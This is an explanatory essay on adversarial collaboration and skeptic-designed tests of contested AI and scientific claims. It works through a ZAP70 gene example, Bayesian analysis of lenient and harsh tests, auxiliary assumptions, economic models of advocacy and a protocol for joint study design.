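# Adversarial collaboration and skeptic-designed tests of contested AI claims

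## Contested AI claims and the choice of who designs the test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about a claim design a study together and agree, before anyone sees the data, on what each possible result would mean. Psychologists developed the method to replace the usual exchange of hostile articles. In a skeptic-designed test, a skeptic alone decides what the test contains and what counts as passing.

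Either method can be used to test a contested AI claim, which is a disputed statement made by an AI system or about one. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, point out that language models now produce more scientific hypotheses than people can practically check by hand, and that the models are prone to making things up. People also make large claims about the models themselves. The proponent maintains that the claim is true, and can be the AI system that made it. The skeptic doubts the claim and has a motive to refute it. Some studies add an arbiter, a neutral person who settles disagreements over the design and may run the study.

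### Two kinds of claim

An AI might answer that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a signal that T cells (a type of white blood cell) release when activated and need in order to multiply. This answer is about the world, and its truth doesn't depend on the AI, so a biologist with the right cells can check it without using the AI.

Other claims concern what an AI can do, or what harm it could cause. Huang and colleagues report that their system POPPER, in which language models test hypotheses against large datasets, validated biological hypotheses about as well as human experts and worked 9.7 times faster. They recruited nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, who each took two tasks from a pool of eighteen. Half the hypotheses in the pool were true and half false. The difference between the experts and POPPER was not statistically significant, but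 Huang and colleagues note that the sample was small, and a skeptic would object strongly to that. A validator that wrongly accepts a quarter of all false hypotheses would still reject all nine false hypotheses in such a pool about one time in thirteen.

Claims about abilities are harder to test because the AI itself is being measured. Its score depends on the model version, the wording of the questions and the harness, which is the software that controls the model's prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. If the system fails, its proponent can blame any of these, and is sometimes right. Claims about dangers may also concern something that has not happened yet, so the two sides must first agree on a sign of it that they can measure today.

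### The ZAP70 claim and a weak test

Suppose the AI that made the ZAP70 claim also proposes a way to check it. The claim passes if a public table of gene activity across human tissues shows that ZAP70 is more active in the tissues where the genes of the IL-2 pathway are more active. One of POPPER's agents proposed this test, and the correlation was statistically significant. The human experts in the same study also used correlations in gene activity.

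Tissues differ in which cells they contain. ZAP70 acts in T cells, which also make IL-2. Spleen has many T cells and muscle has few, so ZAP70 and the IL-2 genes will tend to rise and fall together across the table. So will many other genes that T cells use, whether or not they affect IL-2.

Something similar happens even inside a single tissue. In fat samples from a British study of twins, *Cell-Type Heterogeneity in Adipose Tissue Is Associated with Complex Traits* reports that 11 of the 13 groups of genes with linked activity tracked the proportions of different cell types in the sample. In *Exceptions to Broad Tissue-Specific Transcriptomic Interdependence*, Danielewski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) searched the GTEx collection, which the AI's test would also use, for genes whose activity is independent of the rest. Only one gene qualified in all 34 tissues. This is only indirect support,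 because their definition admits only about the least correlated 5% of genes in each tissue, which limits how many can qualify, and because they looked within tissues, while the AI's test looks across them. A review, *Cell type heterogeneity in gene co-expression networks*, cites contrary evidence from studies in which the core patterns stayed much the same from one cell type to another, though one of those studies covered only genes with high average activity across cell types.

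A skeptic can easily check the correlation test by running it again on a couple of hundred genes picked at random from those that T cells use and counting how many pass. If most of them do, ZAP70's pass was very weak evidence.

A better test interferes with the gene. Tewari, Shayahati and colleagues (2021), in *T cell receptor–dependent S-acylation of ZAP-70 controls activation of T cells*, ran an experiment that could serve as a model, although they weren't trying to refute anyone. To test whether a fatty tag on the ZAP-70 protein matters to its function, they used a line of T cells that lacks ZAP-70. They gave some cells a normal copy of the gene and others a copy that changes one building block of the protein, at position 564, where the tag attaches. They then stimulated the cells through their surface receptor for 24 hours and measured the IL-2 they released. Cells with the normal copy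 made IL-2, but production was suppressed in cells with the altered copy.

This result alone doesn't rule out that the second batch of cells was damaged in some other way. So Tewari and colleagues also treated those cells with two chemicals, a phorbol ester and ionomycin, that bypass ZAP-70 and switch on the machinery downstream of it. The cells activated, which showed that the downstream machinery was intact and the fault lay at ZAP-70. A gene that merely correlates with IL-2 would be unlikely to pass a test like that.

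### What a pass or a failure can mean

Falsification is the attempt to show that a claim is wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that evidence can never finally prove a scientific hypothesis but can refute it. A tester predicts something that should happen if the claim is true, then checks whether it does. The test is useful only when the prediction would probably fail if the claim were false. Huang and colleagues say a test "breaks implication" when the narrower statement it checks could be true even though the main hypothesis is false. A skeptic would say the ZAP70 correlation has this flaw, but Huang and colleagues present the series of tests it comes from as an example of rigorous design. So people can dispute the quality of a test as easily as the claim it checks.

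An auxiliary assumption is anything besides the claim that must hold for the prediction to follow. Tewari and colleagues needed a working antibody to stimulate the cells, an assay that could detect IL-2, and cells with working downstream machinery. A test of an AI's ability needs a fair prompt and a harness that doesn't crash. When a prediction fails, the tester cannot tell by logic alone whether the claim or one of the assumptions was wrong. The bypass chemicals were valuable because they checked one assumption separately.

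A test can therefore produce a false pass, where a false claim passes, or a false failure, where a true claim fails. POPPER produced a false pass for a gene called RAB39A. An agent found strong evidence about DNA variants that affect the gene's activity in neutrophils, a different type of white blood cell. The system counted this as support for the claim that RAB39A regulates IL-2, although the evidence has no bearing on that claim. Tewari and colleagues would have had a false failure if their antibody had spoiled in the fridge. Neither batch of cells would have responded, so the two would have looked alike and a correct claim about ZAP70 would have seemed to fail.

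The ZAP70 correlation looks to be true, but the claim would probably have passed the test even if it were false. A false claim about the next gene on the AI's list could therefore pass the same test.

Preregistration guards against a different problem, which is choosing the analysis after seeing the results. It is a dated public record of the design, the predictions and the analysis, made before anyone collects or examines the data. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, explains that researchers post their plans on a public site and must then concentrate on the results of those plans when they publish. Anything else they find counts as a hypothesis for later. The ZAP70 correlation shows why this helps. The table covers dozens of tissues, biologists could draw the boundary of the "IL-2 pathway" in several places, and there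 is more than one way to compute a correlation. Someone free to try every combination will find one that supports the claim. But preregistration does not make a weak test stronger. An AI could preregister the correlation, follow the plan exactly and still learn almost nothing about ZAP70.

### Four ways to divide the work

Whoever writes the test chooses which auxiliary assumptions to check and which kind of error to guard against. There are four common arrangements.

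| Arrangement | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Proponents and skeptics together | Often an arbiter or a neutral laboratory | Both sides, against predictions they recorded beforehand |
| Skeptic alone | The skeptic | Usually the skeptic | The skeptic, by a pass mark the skeptic set |
| Rival laboratory or outside expert | The rival or expert, often by repeating or adapting the proponent's test | The rival or expert | The rival or expert first, then the rest of the field |
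| Separate model | A second AI model | Software agents, or people following the model's protocol | A fixed statistical rule, or another model |

Joint design is the most demanding option for participants. The University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project, which helps scholars who disagree set up such studies, expects each side to state the other's position in terms the other accepts. Both sides must then agree on a test that they consider fair and that could change their minds, and publish the outcome together whichever side it favors. Under the protocol that Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) set out in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an arbiter records the predictions so that nobody can later misremember them, controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

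A skeptic working alone can arrange a test quickly because nobody else has to consent, but the test is easier to dismiss because the proponent never agreed that it was fair. In the ZAP70 case, the skeptic could run the random-gene check in an afternoon, and the proponent could answer that the skeptic had picked the wrong genes.

Kahneman tells a cautionary story about retests by outsiders. A well-known experiment had found that people walked more slowly after being made to think about old age, and Kahneman relied on it and similar studies in a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He publicly retracted the chapter after others could not reproduce the slow-walking result and most of the similar work lost its credibility. He says the original researchers never conceded.

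A newer option is to have a separate model design the test. In POPPER, one agent designs each test and another carries it out, while a third component screens out tests that seem irrelevant to the hypothesis. A numerical threshold fixed in advance then determines the verdict, so neither a proponent nor a skeptic decides it. This procedure cannot establish whether the tests should have counted as evidence.

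### Where the idea comes from

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper traced objectivity to the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" rather than to the impartiality of individual scientists. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), a survey of people who had tried the method, opens with that phrase.

The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez tried a form of adversarial collaboration in 1988, after reaching opposite results on whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they went through each other's procedures, listed the differences that might explain the conflict and designed four experiments together. *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes their work as apparently the first published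 adversarial collaboration in psychology, and one that resolved much, but not all, of the dispute.

Kahneman later coined the name. In July 2001, Mellers and colleagues published a study that introduced adversarial collaboration as a new method. Locke wrote to them that it was good but not new, and that November the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) with their apology to him, Latham and Erez. Berger (2022), in *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off*, quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock as saying that Kahneman "would be quick to say he didn't invent the concept", only the phrase.

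Adversarial collaboration remains rare. Isch and colleagues searched for published examples and found 17, dated from 1988 to 2024, though they warn that their list is probably incomplete. The topics range from regret to parapsychology, and none of the titles concerns AI, so most of what we know about how opponents behave in a joint study comes from disputes over claims about people.

### Decision or stalemate

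A test is decisive when each side agreed in advance that some possible results would change its position, and the actual result did. Cory Clark, who directs the Pennsylvania project, described this advance agreement to Berger as the "conditions of falsifiability". Before the study, everyone names a finding that would make them modify their view at least slightly. For ZAP70, the proponent might promise to drop the claim if cells without the gene make as much IL-2 as cells with it, and the skeptic might promise to accept it if production falls without the gene and recovers when the gene is restored.

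The second half is harder, because a skeptic shown a result like that of Tewari and colleagues could still object that a laboratory cell line is not a living immune system, or that "regulates" ought to mean more than "is necessary for". Such objections may be reasonable, or they may be excuses that nobody thought of until the result came in. If both sides keep their positions and go on disputing what the result means, the outcome is a stalemate.

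Mellers and colleagues began their article by admitting that they had disagreed at the start and still disagreed. They argued that a collaboration can succeed without agreement if it yields surprising results and testable ideas for the next study. That is a sensible standard for psychologists who have time to run more studies. It is less useful to a drug company that must choose which of an AI's five hundred genes to pursue, or to a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release. They need to know whether a test designed by opponents can produce a decision, and under what conditions.

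## How the designer's interest affects what a result proves

Any pass-or-fail test can be described by the chance that a true claim passes and the chance that a false claim passes. The designer has a good deal of control over both, and can raise them by making the test easier or lower them by making it harder.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what a result is then worth. It starts from a prior, which is the probability that someone gives the claim before the test. After a pass,

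probability that the claim is true = (prior × chance that a true claim passes) ÷ (overall chance of a pass)

The overall chance of a pass is prior × (chance that a true claim passes) + (1 − prior) × (chance that a false claim passes). The same formula gives the overall chance of a failure when the chances of failing replace the chances of passing.

### Lenient, harsh and fair tests

Suppose half of 200 claims like the one about ZAP70 are true, so each has a prior of 0.5. The proponent picks an easy test, such as the correlation in gene activity across tissues, that 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones pass. (These percentages and those below are illustrative.) Then 95 true claims and 60 false ones pass, so a claim that passes is true with probability 95/155, or 0.61. The other 5 true claims and 40 false ones fail, so a claim that fails is true with probability 5/45, or 0.11.

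A skeptic who chooses the test might require that blocking ZAP70 lower IL-2 in the blood of live mice, where there may be too little to measure reliably. Suppose 100 true claims and 100 false ones face tests this strict, and 40 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones pass. A pass raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.5 to 0.89, but a failure lowers it only to 0.39, because 60 of the 155 claims that fail are true.

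A test that both sides could accept might pass 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Removing the gene from cultured cells and then restoring it, with controls, could come close to those rates.

| Test | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure | Wrong verdicts in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent's lenient test | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 65 |
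| Skeptic's harsh test | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 65 |
| Test acceptable to both | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 15 |

A one-sided test is most informative when its result goes against the designer's interest. A failure on the proponent's own test counts against the claim, and a pass on the skeptic's test counts in its favor. Results the designers hoped for shift a neutral reader's confidence in the claim by only about 11 percentage points.

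Either one-sided test gives an informative result only 45 times in 200. The other 155 times, it gives the result its designer wanted, and the reader learns little. The test acceptable to both sides gives strong evidence whichever way it comes out.

The conclusion also depends on the reader's prior. Someone who gives the claim a prior probability of 0.1 would be at 0.47 after it passes the harsh test, still leaning slightly against it, or at 0.67 after it passes the fairer test instead. So a skeptic can set a hard test, see the claim pass, and reasonably remain unconvinced.

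The designer's motive is not in the formula, so readers who knew the two numbers could ignore who wrote the test. They usually don't know them, and the motive is a clue to their likely values, though it can be misleading. A confident proponent may set a demanding test to impress experts, and a careless skeptic may write exam questions whose answers are already on the web.

### Does a skeptic's motive make a test severe?

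Some advocates of adversarial collaboration base much of their case on the researchers' motives. Ceci, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Collaboration: An Undervalued Approach in Behavioral Science*, argued that the method may matter as much as preregistration and other open science reforms. In *Teams of Rivals* (2025), an *American Scientist* article, the same four psychologists wrote that each side's "strong motivation" to test the other's predictions severely should give readers more confidence in the eventual conclusions.

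The idea of a severe test comes partly from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. In her blog reply, *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)* (2025), she mostly agrees, accepting that open science is not enough because nothing in it obliges a research team to include anyone who is trying to prove the team wrong. Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and two coauthors had similarly complained in *Keep your enemies close* (2022) that open-science rules cannot stop researchers from picking definitions that protect their favorite theory.

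But the designer's motive alone does not make a test severe in Mayo's sense. For her, a claim passes a severe test only if the data fit it well and the test would probably have caught any flaws in the claim. A skeptic certainly has a reason to stop false claims from passing, but the easiest way to do that is to stop everything from passing. If a test passed only 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones, it would look very tough, yet neither a pass nor a failure would change a neutral reader's 0.5 probability that the claim is true.

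In a joint study, the proponent has the opposite motive and will object to a test that true claims would fail. Together, the two motives favor the kind of test in the bottom row of the table. The argument of Ceci and colleagues is therefore fairly convincing for adversarial collaborations, their subject, but much weaker for a test that a skeptic designs alone. Mayo records that they also compare the opponents in such a study to the "red team" members whom technology companies employ to find flaws in code. The comparison is imperfect because a red-teamer who finds a bug can show it to everyone, while a skeptic whose test a claim has failed must still show that the test was fair.

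Wanting to win is also different from wanting to know. In a comment under her post, Mayo says that most of the time people are not driven by the desire to find things out, and that gathering evidence to make one's case is often perfectly proper. A severe test needs somebody prepared to risk being wrong, and a person hostile to a claim may not be.

Mayo also objects to the calculation itself. She rejects the common view that a claim has passed a good test if the data are more probable when it is true than when it is false, because selective reporting makes such a fit easy to find. Suppose a researcher runs ten independent versions of the fair test and publishes one that passed. Taken at face value, the pass is 18 times likelier for a true claim than for a false one (0.90 against 0.05), so belief rises from 0.50 to 0.95. But a false claim has a 40% chance of passing at least one of the ten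 tests, and a true claim is almost certain to, so a reader who allows for the selection should raise belief only to about 0.71.

Bayesian statisticians could reply that this reader has only applied Bayes' rule to a fuller description of what happened, and that someone who saw all ten results, including the nine failures, would hardly believe the claim. The Bayesians van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers maintain that their methods can deliver severe tests without error probabilities. Mayo thinks the two camps are using the same words for different things, and has invited these critics to an adversarial collaboration on the question. For a contested AI claim, the disagreement matters most when some attempts are missing from the record, because both camps can spot the selection if every attempt is on file.

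### A failed test does not say what failed

So far both sides have agreed on the two numbers. In practice they often disagree about them, because the numbers depend on auxiliary assumptions.

A failed prediction shows that the claim being tested or at least one of its auxiliary assumptions is false, but it doesn't show which. This is the Duhem-Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls it holist underdetermination.

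In 1850 Léon Foucault set out to compare the speed of light in air and in water, because the theory that light consists of particles predicted that it would be faster in water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describe the result as a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one. Nobody can conclude anything from that about the speed of light, let alone what light is made of, without further assumptions.

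Blaming an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction is sometimes correct. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. As Gershman (2019) recounts, Le Verrier died convinced that Vulcan existed, and many astronomers reported seeing it. Vulcan did not exist, and the discrepancy came from an error in Newton's theory, which Einstein's replaced. Both explanations kept Newton's theory by adding an unseen planet, so nobody could have told from their form which one was right.

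Two reasonable people can start with the same confidence in a claim and still disagree about it after seeing the same test fail. Suppose a skeptic and a proponent both give the claim a probability of 0.6. The test depends on one assumption, say that the harness works properly, which is independent of whether the claim is true. If the claim and the assumption are both true, the test never fails. If either is false, it fails with probability 0.8. The skeptic gives the assumption a probability of 0.95, and the proponent gives it 0.5.

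The test's failure rules out the case in which the claim and the auxiliary are both true. The skeptic had given that case a probability of 0.57 (0.6 × 0.95), which leaves 0.43. Only 0.03 of that belongs to the case in which the claim is true and the auxiliary is false. Failure was equally likely in all the remaining cases, so the skeptic's belief in the claim falls to 0.03/0.43, or 0.07. The proponent had given the ruled-out case a probability of 0.30, which leaves 0.70. Of that, 0.30 belongs to the case in which the claim is true and the auxiliary is false, so the proponent's belief falls only to 0.30/0.70, or 0.43.

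The proponent and the skeptic began in complete agreement about the claim, saw the same result, and made no arithmetic mistakes. But the proponent now thinks the harness is probably broken (trust in it has dropped from 0.5 to 0.29), while the skeptic still trusts it at 0.88.

The skeptic thought a true claim had a 96% chance of passing the test, while the proponent, who considered the test harsh, put the chance at only 60%. Both thought a false claim would pass 20% of the time. A pass would have left their confidence in the claim close together, at 0.88 for the skeptic and 0.82 for the proponent, but a failure left them further apart. Disputes about auxiliaries therefore tend to follow failures. One example is the argument over two different scores that one model received on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI systems, where the disputed auxiliary is the harness.

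Philosophers dispute whether Bayes' rule solves the Duhem-Quine problem. In *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), Michael Strevens argues that the standard Bayesian answer begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and he offers a different Bayesian answer. A more practical weakness of the calculation above is that it takes each side's trust in the auxiliary as given, so it explains the disagreement but doesn't show whose trust in the harness was justified.

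A separate check on the auxiliary assumption can help. Suppose a working harness passes a control task 95% of the time and a broken one passes 5% of the time. If the harness passes, the proponent's trust in it rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the failure then lowers the proponent's belief in the claim to 0.07, the same level the skeptic reached without the check. The skeptic, who now trusts the harness even more, ends below 0.01. Tewari and colleagues ran this kind of check on the machinery downstream of ZAP-70 by giving their T cells bypass chemicals.

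The formula gives the same answer whether the check comes before or after the main result, but the order strongly affects how people respond. A proponent who has just seen the claim fail has a motive to find fault with the control task too, which has its own auxiliary assumptions. Before the result is in, a proponent who says the harness is probably broken is only asking for a better one.

### Why an opponent might agree to a fair test

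A theorem about beliefs suggests why either side might give up a test that leans its way. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, consider two people who start with different priors. Roughly, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other's belief, on average, closer to their own prior, because each thinks the truth is on their side.

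The three tests above illustrate this. Suppose the proponent's belief in the claim starts at 0.80 and the skeptic's at 0.20, and they agree on how each test works. The proponent expects the fair test to raise the skeptic's belief to 0.60 on average, but the proponent's own lenient test to raise it only to 0.25. Similarly, the skeptic expects the fair test to lower the proponent's belief to 0.45 on average, but the skeptic's own harsh test to lower it only to 0.75. Someone who sincerely wants to change an opponent's mind should therefore prefer the fair test.

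This depends on whom the designer wants to convince. An opponent recognizes a lenient test and discounts the pass, but investors or newspaper readers may not. A company that cares mainly about them has good reason to keep its easy test, and the theorem gives no reason to expect otherwise. The theorem also assumes that both sides agree on how the experiment works, which they don't when they are fighting over the harness.

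### What economists found about interested parties

Economists have studied the closely related problem of how much a decision maker can learn from people who want a particular decision. Their models cover what evidence these people look for, what they reveal, and which tests they choose. The models support the usual hope that competition will reveal all the relevant information, but only under certain conditions.

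Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined parties who hold verifiable evidence, which they may hide but not forge. They found that such evidence can come out even without competition between the parties. Suppose a laboratory has measured how often its model makes things up, and can publish the figure or say nothing. If readers know that the laboratory has the figure and wants to look good, they will treat silence as a sign of a bad figure. A laboratory with a middling figure then does better to publish it. Readers will then assume that silent laboratories have even worse figures, so those with slightly worse figures publish too, and so on until only those with the worst figures stay silent.

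The argument requires readers to know what evidence exists and what the laboratory wants, and to draw the right conclusion from silence. Milgrom and Roberts found that for less sophisticated readers, competition is not generally enough either, unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. When the parties are opposed, one of them wants the evidence published whatever it shows, so readers need to know and infer much less.

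This is the best case for relying on a skeptic. Vaccari (2023) notes that it works when the parties are well informed and misreporting is prohibitively difficult or risky, but that in many situations misreporting is feasible. Skeptics of AI claims are also often poorly informed. An outsider who doesn't know about an embarrassing internal result cannot publish it.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* assumes that somebody already has the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask who will look for it. In their model, the decision maker cannot verify how hard an investigator worked or make pay depend on what the investigator found, so pay can depend only on the final decision. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain why this is a problem for a single neutral investigator. If the investigator finds evidence both for and against a policy,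 the two cancel out and the decision maker keeps the status quo, just as if the investigator had found nothing.

Suppose that each search, for or against, has a 40% chance of finding something, and that the investigator earns a fee only if the decision moves away from the status quo. Searching one side gives a 40% chance of the fee, and searching both raises it only to 48%, because the findings may cancel out. Few people would do twice the work for that small gain. To get both sides investigated, the decision maker would have to offer a fee of 12.5 times the cost of a search.

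When each side has its own advocate, each advocate earns a fee only if the decision goes their way. For each, this happens with probability 0.24, when they find something and the other doesn't, so a fee of about 4.2 times the cost of a search is just enough to cover the work on average. This is the case for a dedicated skeptic even when honest neutral investigators are available. It holds only under the model's assumptions that effort is costly and hard to observe and that pay depends on the decision. If an arbiter could be paid directly for careful work, the advantage of using advocates would shrink or vanish.

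Beniers and colleagues let the advocates search in two rounds and found that once one has turned up evidence, the other may give up, because the best outcome it can still get is the status quo. To keep the second advocate working, the decision maker must pay for that outcome, and ends up paying both advocates more than their effort costs. Letting one side search first and the other respond reduces the overpayment but makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

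Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, showed that competition can reduce the amount of information revealed. In their example, two drug companies must decide whether to reveal how well their drugs work. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% while its silent rival sells to 40%, so both stay silent, whereas a cartel maximizing joint sales would have both reveal.

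If each company can test the other's drug, however, each gains by exposing its rival. Full disclosure then becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither company could do better by changing only its own choice. Gentzkow and Kamenica showed more generally when competition is guaranteed never to leave people with less information than collusion would, whatever the parties want. This holds if and only if each party alone can raise the total information to any higher level that the parties could reach together. They call such an environment Blackwell-connected, after the statistician David Blackwell. The guarantee also requires that tests cost nothing, that everyone sees the results and that the parties move at the same time. If they take turns, each may withhold information for fear of what the other would reveal next.

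Competition between a skeptic and a developer is guaranteed to help only if the skeptic can match what the developer could reveal. A skeptic who lacks access to a model's internal version, or the money to run it ten thousand times, cannot do that. Competition may still help. In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, two competing parties who revealed information one after the other revealed more in total than a single party did.

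When revealing evidence is costly, a decision maker can be worse off with two parties than with one, even if the two are direct opponents. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models parties who each have some independent evidence, or none, and may reveal it or stay silent. If revealing it is costly, adding another party makes each of them reveal less. A party that stays silent to save the cost knows that the decision maker will think worse of its case than the evidence warrants. But it expects the opponent's evidence to correct that impression, on average, so it loses less by staying silent.

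The effect reverses when the penalty is for hiding evidence. A party that hides bad news leaves the decision maker with too favorable a view, and expects the opponent's evidence to correct it. Each party therefore gains less by hiding, so everyone reveals more, and adding a party always helps. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years. Preregistration exposes researchers to a milder penalty, because anyone can look up a registered test and ask why its results never appeared.

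## How opponents design a study together

Suppose a company claims that its AI tutor raises students' exam scores by 10 points out of 100, and a psychologist thinks that students rely on the tutor and learn nothing extra. If they agree to run a study together, they can follow the protocol that Mellers and colleagues published in 2001. It grew out of an awkward collaboration between Kahneman and his opponent in that study, Ralph Hertwig. Kahneman recalls that both badly wanted to win and did not fully trust each other. Much of the protocol addresses how people in that position are likely to behave.

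### Agreeing on the question

Opponents first have to agree on how to word their disagreement. The company might mean that students score higher while they have the tutor open, and the psychologist might mean that they know no more once it is off. Both could be right, and they would see early on that they were making different claims if each restated the other's position, as Clark, Tetlock and their coauthors advise in *Keep your enemies close*.

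Even experts can mean different things by the same word. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Peters and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of 15 teams of neuroscientists with opposing views. The two camps in a team could differ over the meaning of words as central as "representation" or "generalization". For some teams, agreeing on definitions largely resolved the controversy, but more often a real disagreement remained. Opponents who skip this step may run a sound experiment, only for the losing side to object, correctly, that it tested something else.

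Next they need a situation in which they expect different results. An exam taken without the tutor, a month after students use it, would be a good choice because the company predicts a gain of 10 points and the psychologist predicts none. Marks on homework done with the tutor would be much weaker evidence. If the company gives a 90% chance that those marks will rise and the psychologist gives 80%, a rise favors the company's view by only 9 to 8.

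Researchers working alone are bad at finding such cases. Kahneman thinks that they intuitively choose experiments likely to support their views, without noticing that they are doing so. Publishing every result would not fix this, because the problem is which experiments they run, not which results they hide. An opponent helps by pushing for experiments whose results might embarrass the researcher.

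The two sides must then agree on measures and auxiliary assumptions. The exam has to cover what the tutor taught, the comparison group has to get as much study time, and the students have to actually use the tutor. Each of these needs a check, such as a minimum number of logged hours with the tutor. If the two sides don't agree on the checks beforehand, the company can respond to a bad result by saying, perhaps correctly, that the students hardly used the program.

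People can be stubborn about methods. Kahneman admits that he accepts as challenges to his theories "only experiments that are done my way", which for him means simple, natural situations and a separate group of participants for each version of a question. He would not take a contrary result very seriously if an opponent got it by other methods. It is better to discover such preferences before anyone pays for the study. Under the protocol, if one side relies on a disputed unpublished finding, the first joint study should include a replication of it.

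### What the arbiter does

Kahneman and Hertwig needed an arbiter they both trusted and chose Barbara Mellers. An arbiter's most important work is taking notes. Kahneman says a lot of this turned out to be necessary, because the two sides later argued about exactly what they had predicted.

Besides controlling the data, the arbiter settles disagreements over the design of further studies, limits how much each side may write in the final article, and has the casting vote on the choice of journal. Without an arbiter, either side can stall until the other gives up. Mellers and colleagues wanted the work done quickly, to deadlines fixed in advance, because they thought delay would cause discord.

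For the tutor study, the arbiter might assign students to groups at random and have the exams marked by people who don't know which students had the tutor. If the company did these things itself on its own platform, the psychologist would have to take its word for which students dropped out and why. Some joint studies have neutral laboratories collect the data, as the Cogitate test of two theories of consciousness did.

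### Writing down what each result would mean

About forty years before his lecture, Kahneman and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in an effect they were studying together, and they decided to settle it by experiment. He would design a study, get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and run it. The results would come out as he had predicted, but within minutes Treisman would find a plausible reason why they fitted her view. Eventually she designed a test of his theory. The results came out as she had predicted, and he found a way to reconcile them with his view. They needed eight more years to publish the experiments.

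Kahneman says that seeing an unwelcome result gives people a "15 IQ point benefit" in explaining it away. Before the experiment, reconciling that result with their theory requires an addition to the theory that is hard to find, so it takes less effort to concede for the time being. Once they know the result, they can work backward from it, which is much easier. He thinks people do this in good faith.

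So an agreement in advance creates a record of what each side accepted, though it does not guarantee that anyone will change their mind. Under the protocol, participants also say how they would interpret results that go against them. If the company later says that one month was too long to wait before the exam, everyone can see that it accepted the month when it expected to win.

The written rule should include numbers. Suppose exam scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each group has 128 students. The measured difference between the groups then has a standard error of 20 × √(2/128), or 2.5 points. The two sides might agree that a difference of 7 points or more supports the company, 3 or less supports the psychologist, and anything in between is inconclusive. If the true gain is 10 points, this study would wrongly support the psychologist about once in 400 tries and would be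 inconclusive about 11% of the time.

With only 30 students in each group, the standard error would be 5.2 points and the same rule would wrongly support the psychologist about 9% of the time, so the company would be right to refuse that study. Without any rule, both sides could claim victory after a difference of 5 points.

Opponents also benefit from planning for results that nobody expects. Kahneman had claimed that people kick themselves more over things they did than over things they failed to do. Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec had found that old people spend more time regretting what they did not do. Kahneman answered that this late regret is wistful and not very intense, and the three of them ran an experiment to test this. Kahneman said that "everyone was wrong" after it showed that such regret is mostly wistful but can be intense.

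### From the registry to the joint article

The opponents then preregister the plan. Some go further and write a registered report, which a journal reviews and accepts based on the plan, before there are any results. In *Adversarial Collaborations*, Jussim, Clark and Ferguson discuss a recommendation to combine adversarial collaboration with registered reports, because a registered report holds the adversaries to an explicit plan and limits later quibbling over their predictions.

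Psychologist Lee Jussim describes retesting a much-cited 2012 study reporting bias against women applying for jobs in science. He and a colleague doubted the finding, while two collaborators thought it more likely to hold up. Together they planned three larger studies that followed the original method almost exactly. One journal rejected the plan, and another, *Meta-Psychology*, provisionally accepted it before the results were known. The results then showed that science faculty were biased against the male applicants, the opposite of the original finding. An editor who had seen those results first might have judged the method by whether they liked the answer.

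Under the protocol, everyone accepts from the start that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the data. This makes use of the new explanations people come up with when a result goes against them. If the tutor fails its exam and the company then notices that students were copying its answers, the company can propose a second study with a version that won't give answers, which turns its objection into a prediction that can fail. Without a second round, the company would probably make the same objection in a hostile journal comment, where nobody would have to test it.

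Further rounds also give a false claim more chances to pass by luck, so the final article has to report all of them.

The participants also agree in advance to write one joint article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the methods, the results and any conclusions both sides accept. If they still disagree, each side adds its own discussion, at a length fixed beforehand. Separate discussions matter because readers assume that every author agrees with every sentence. Blohm and colleagues found this a problem in jointly written papers and suggest labeling whose position each passage gives, or writing the disputed part as a dialogue. If the positions aren't kept distinct, the opponents may publish a vague compromise that neither side believes.

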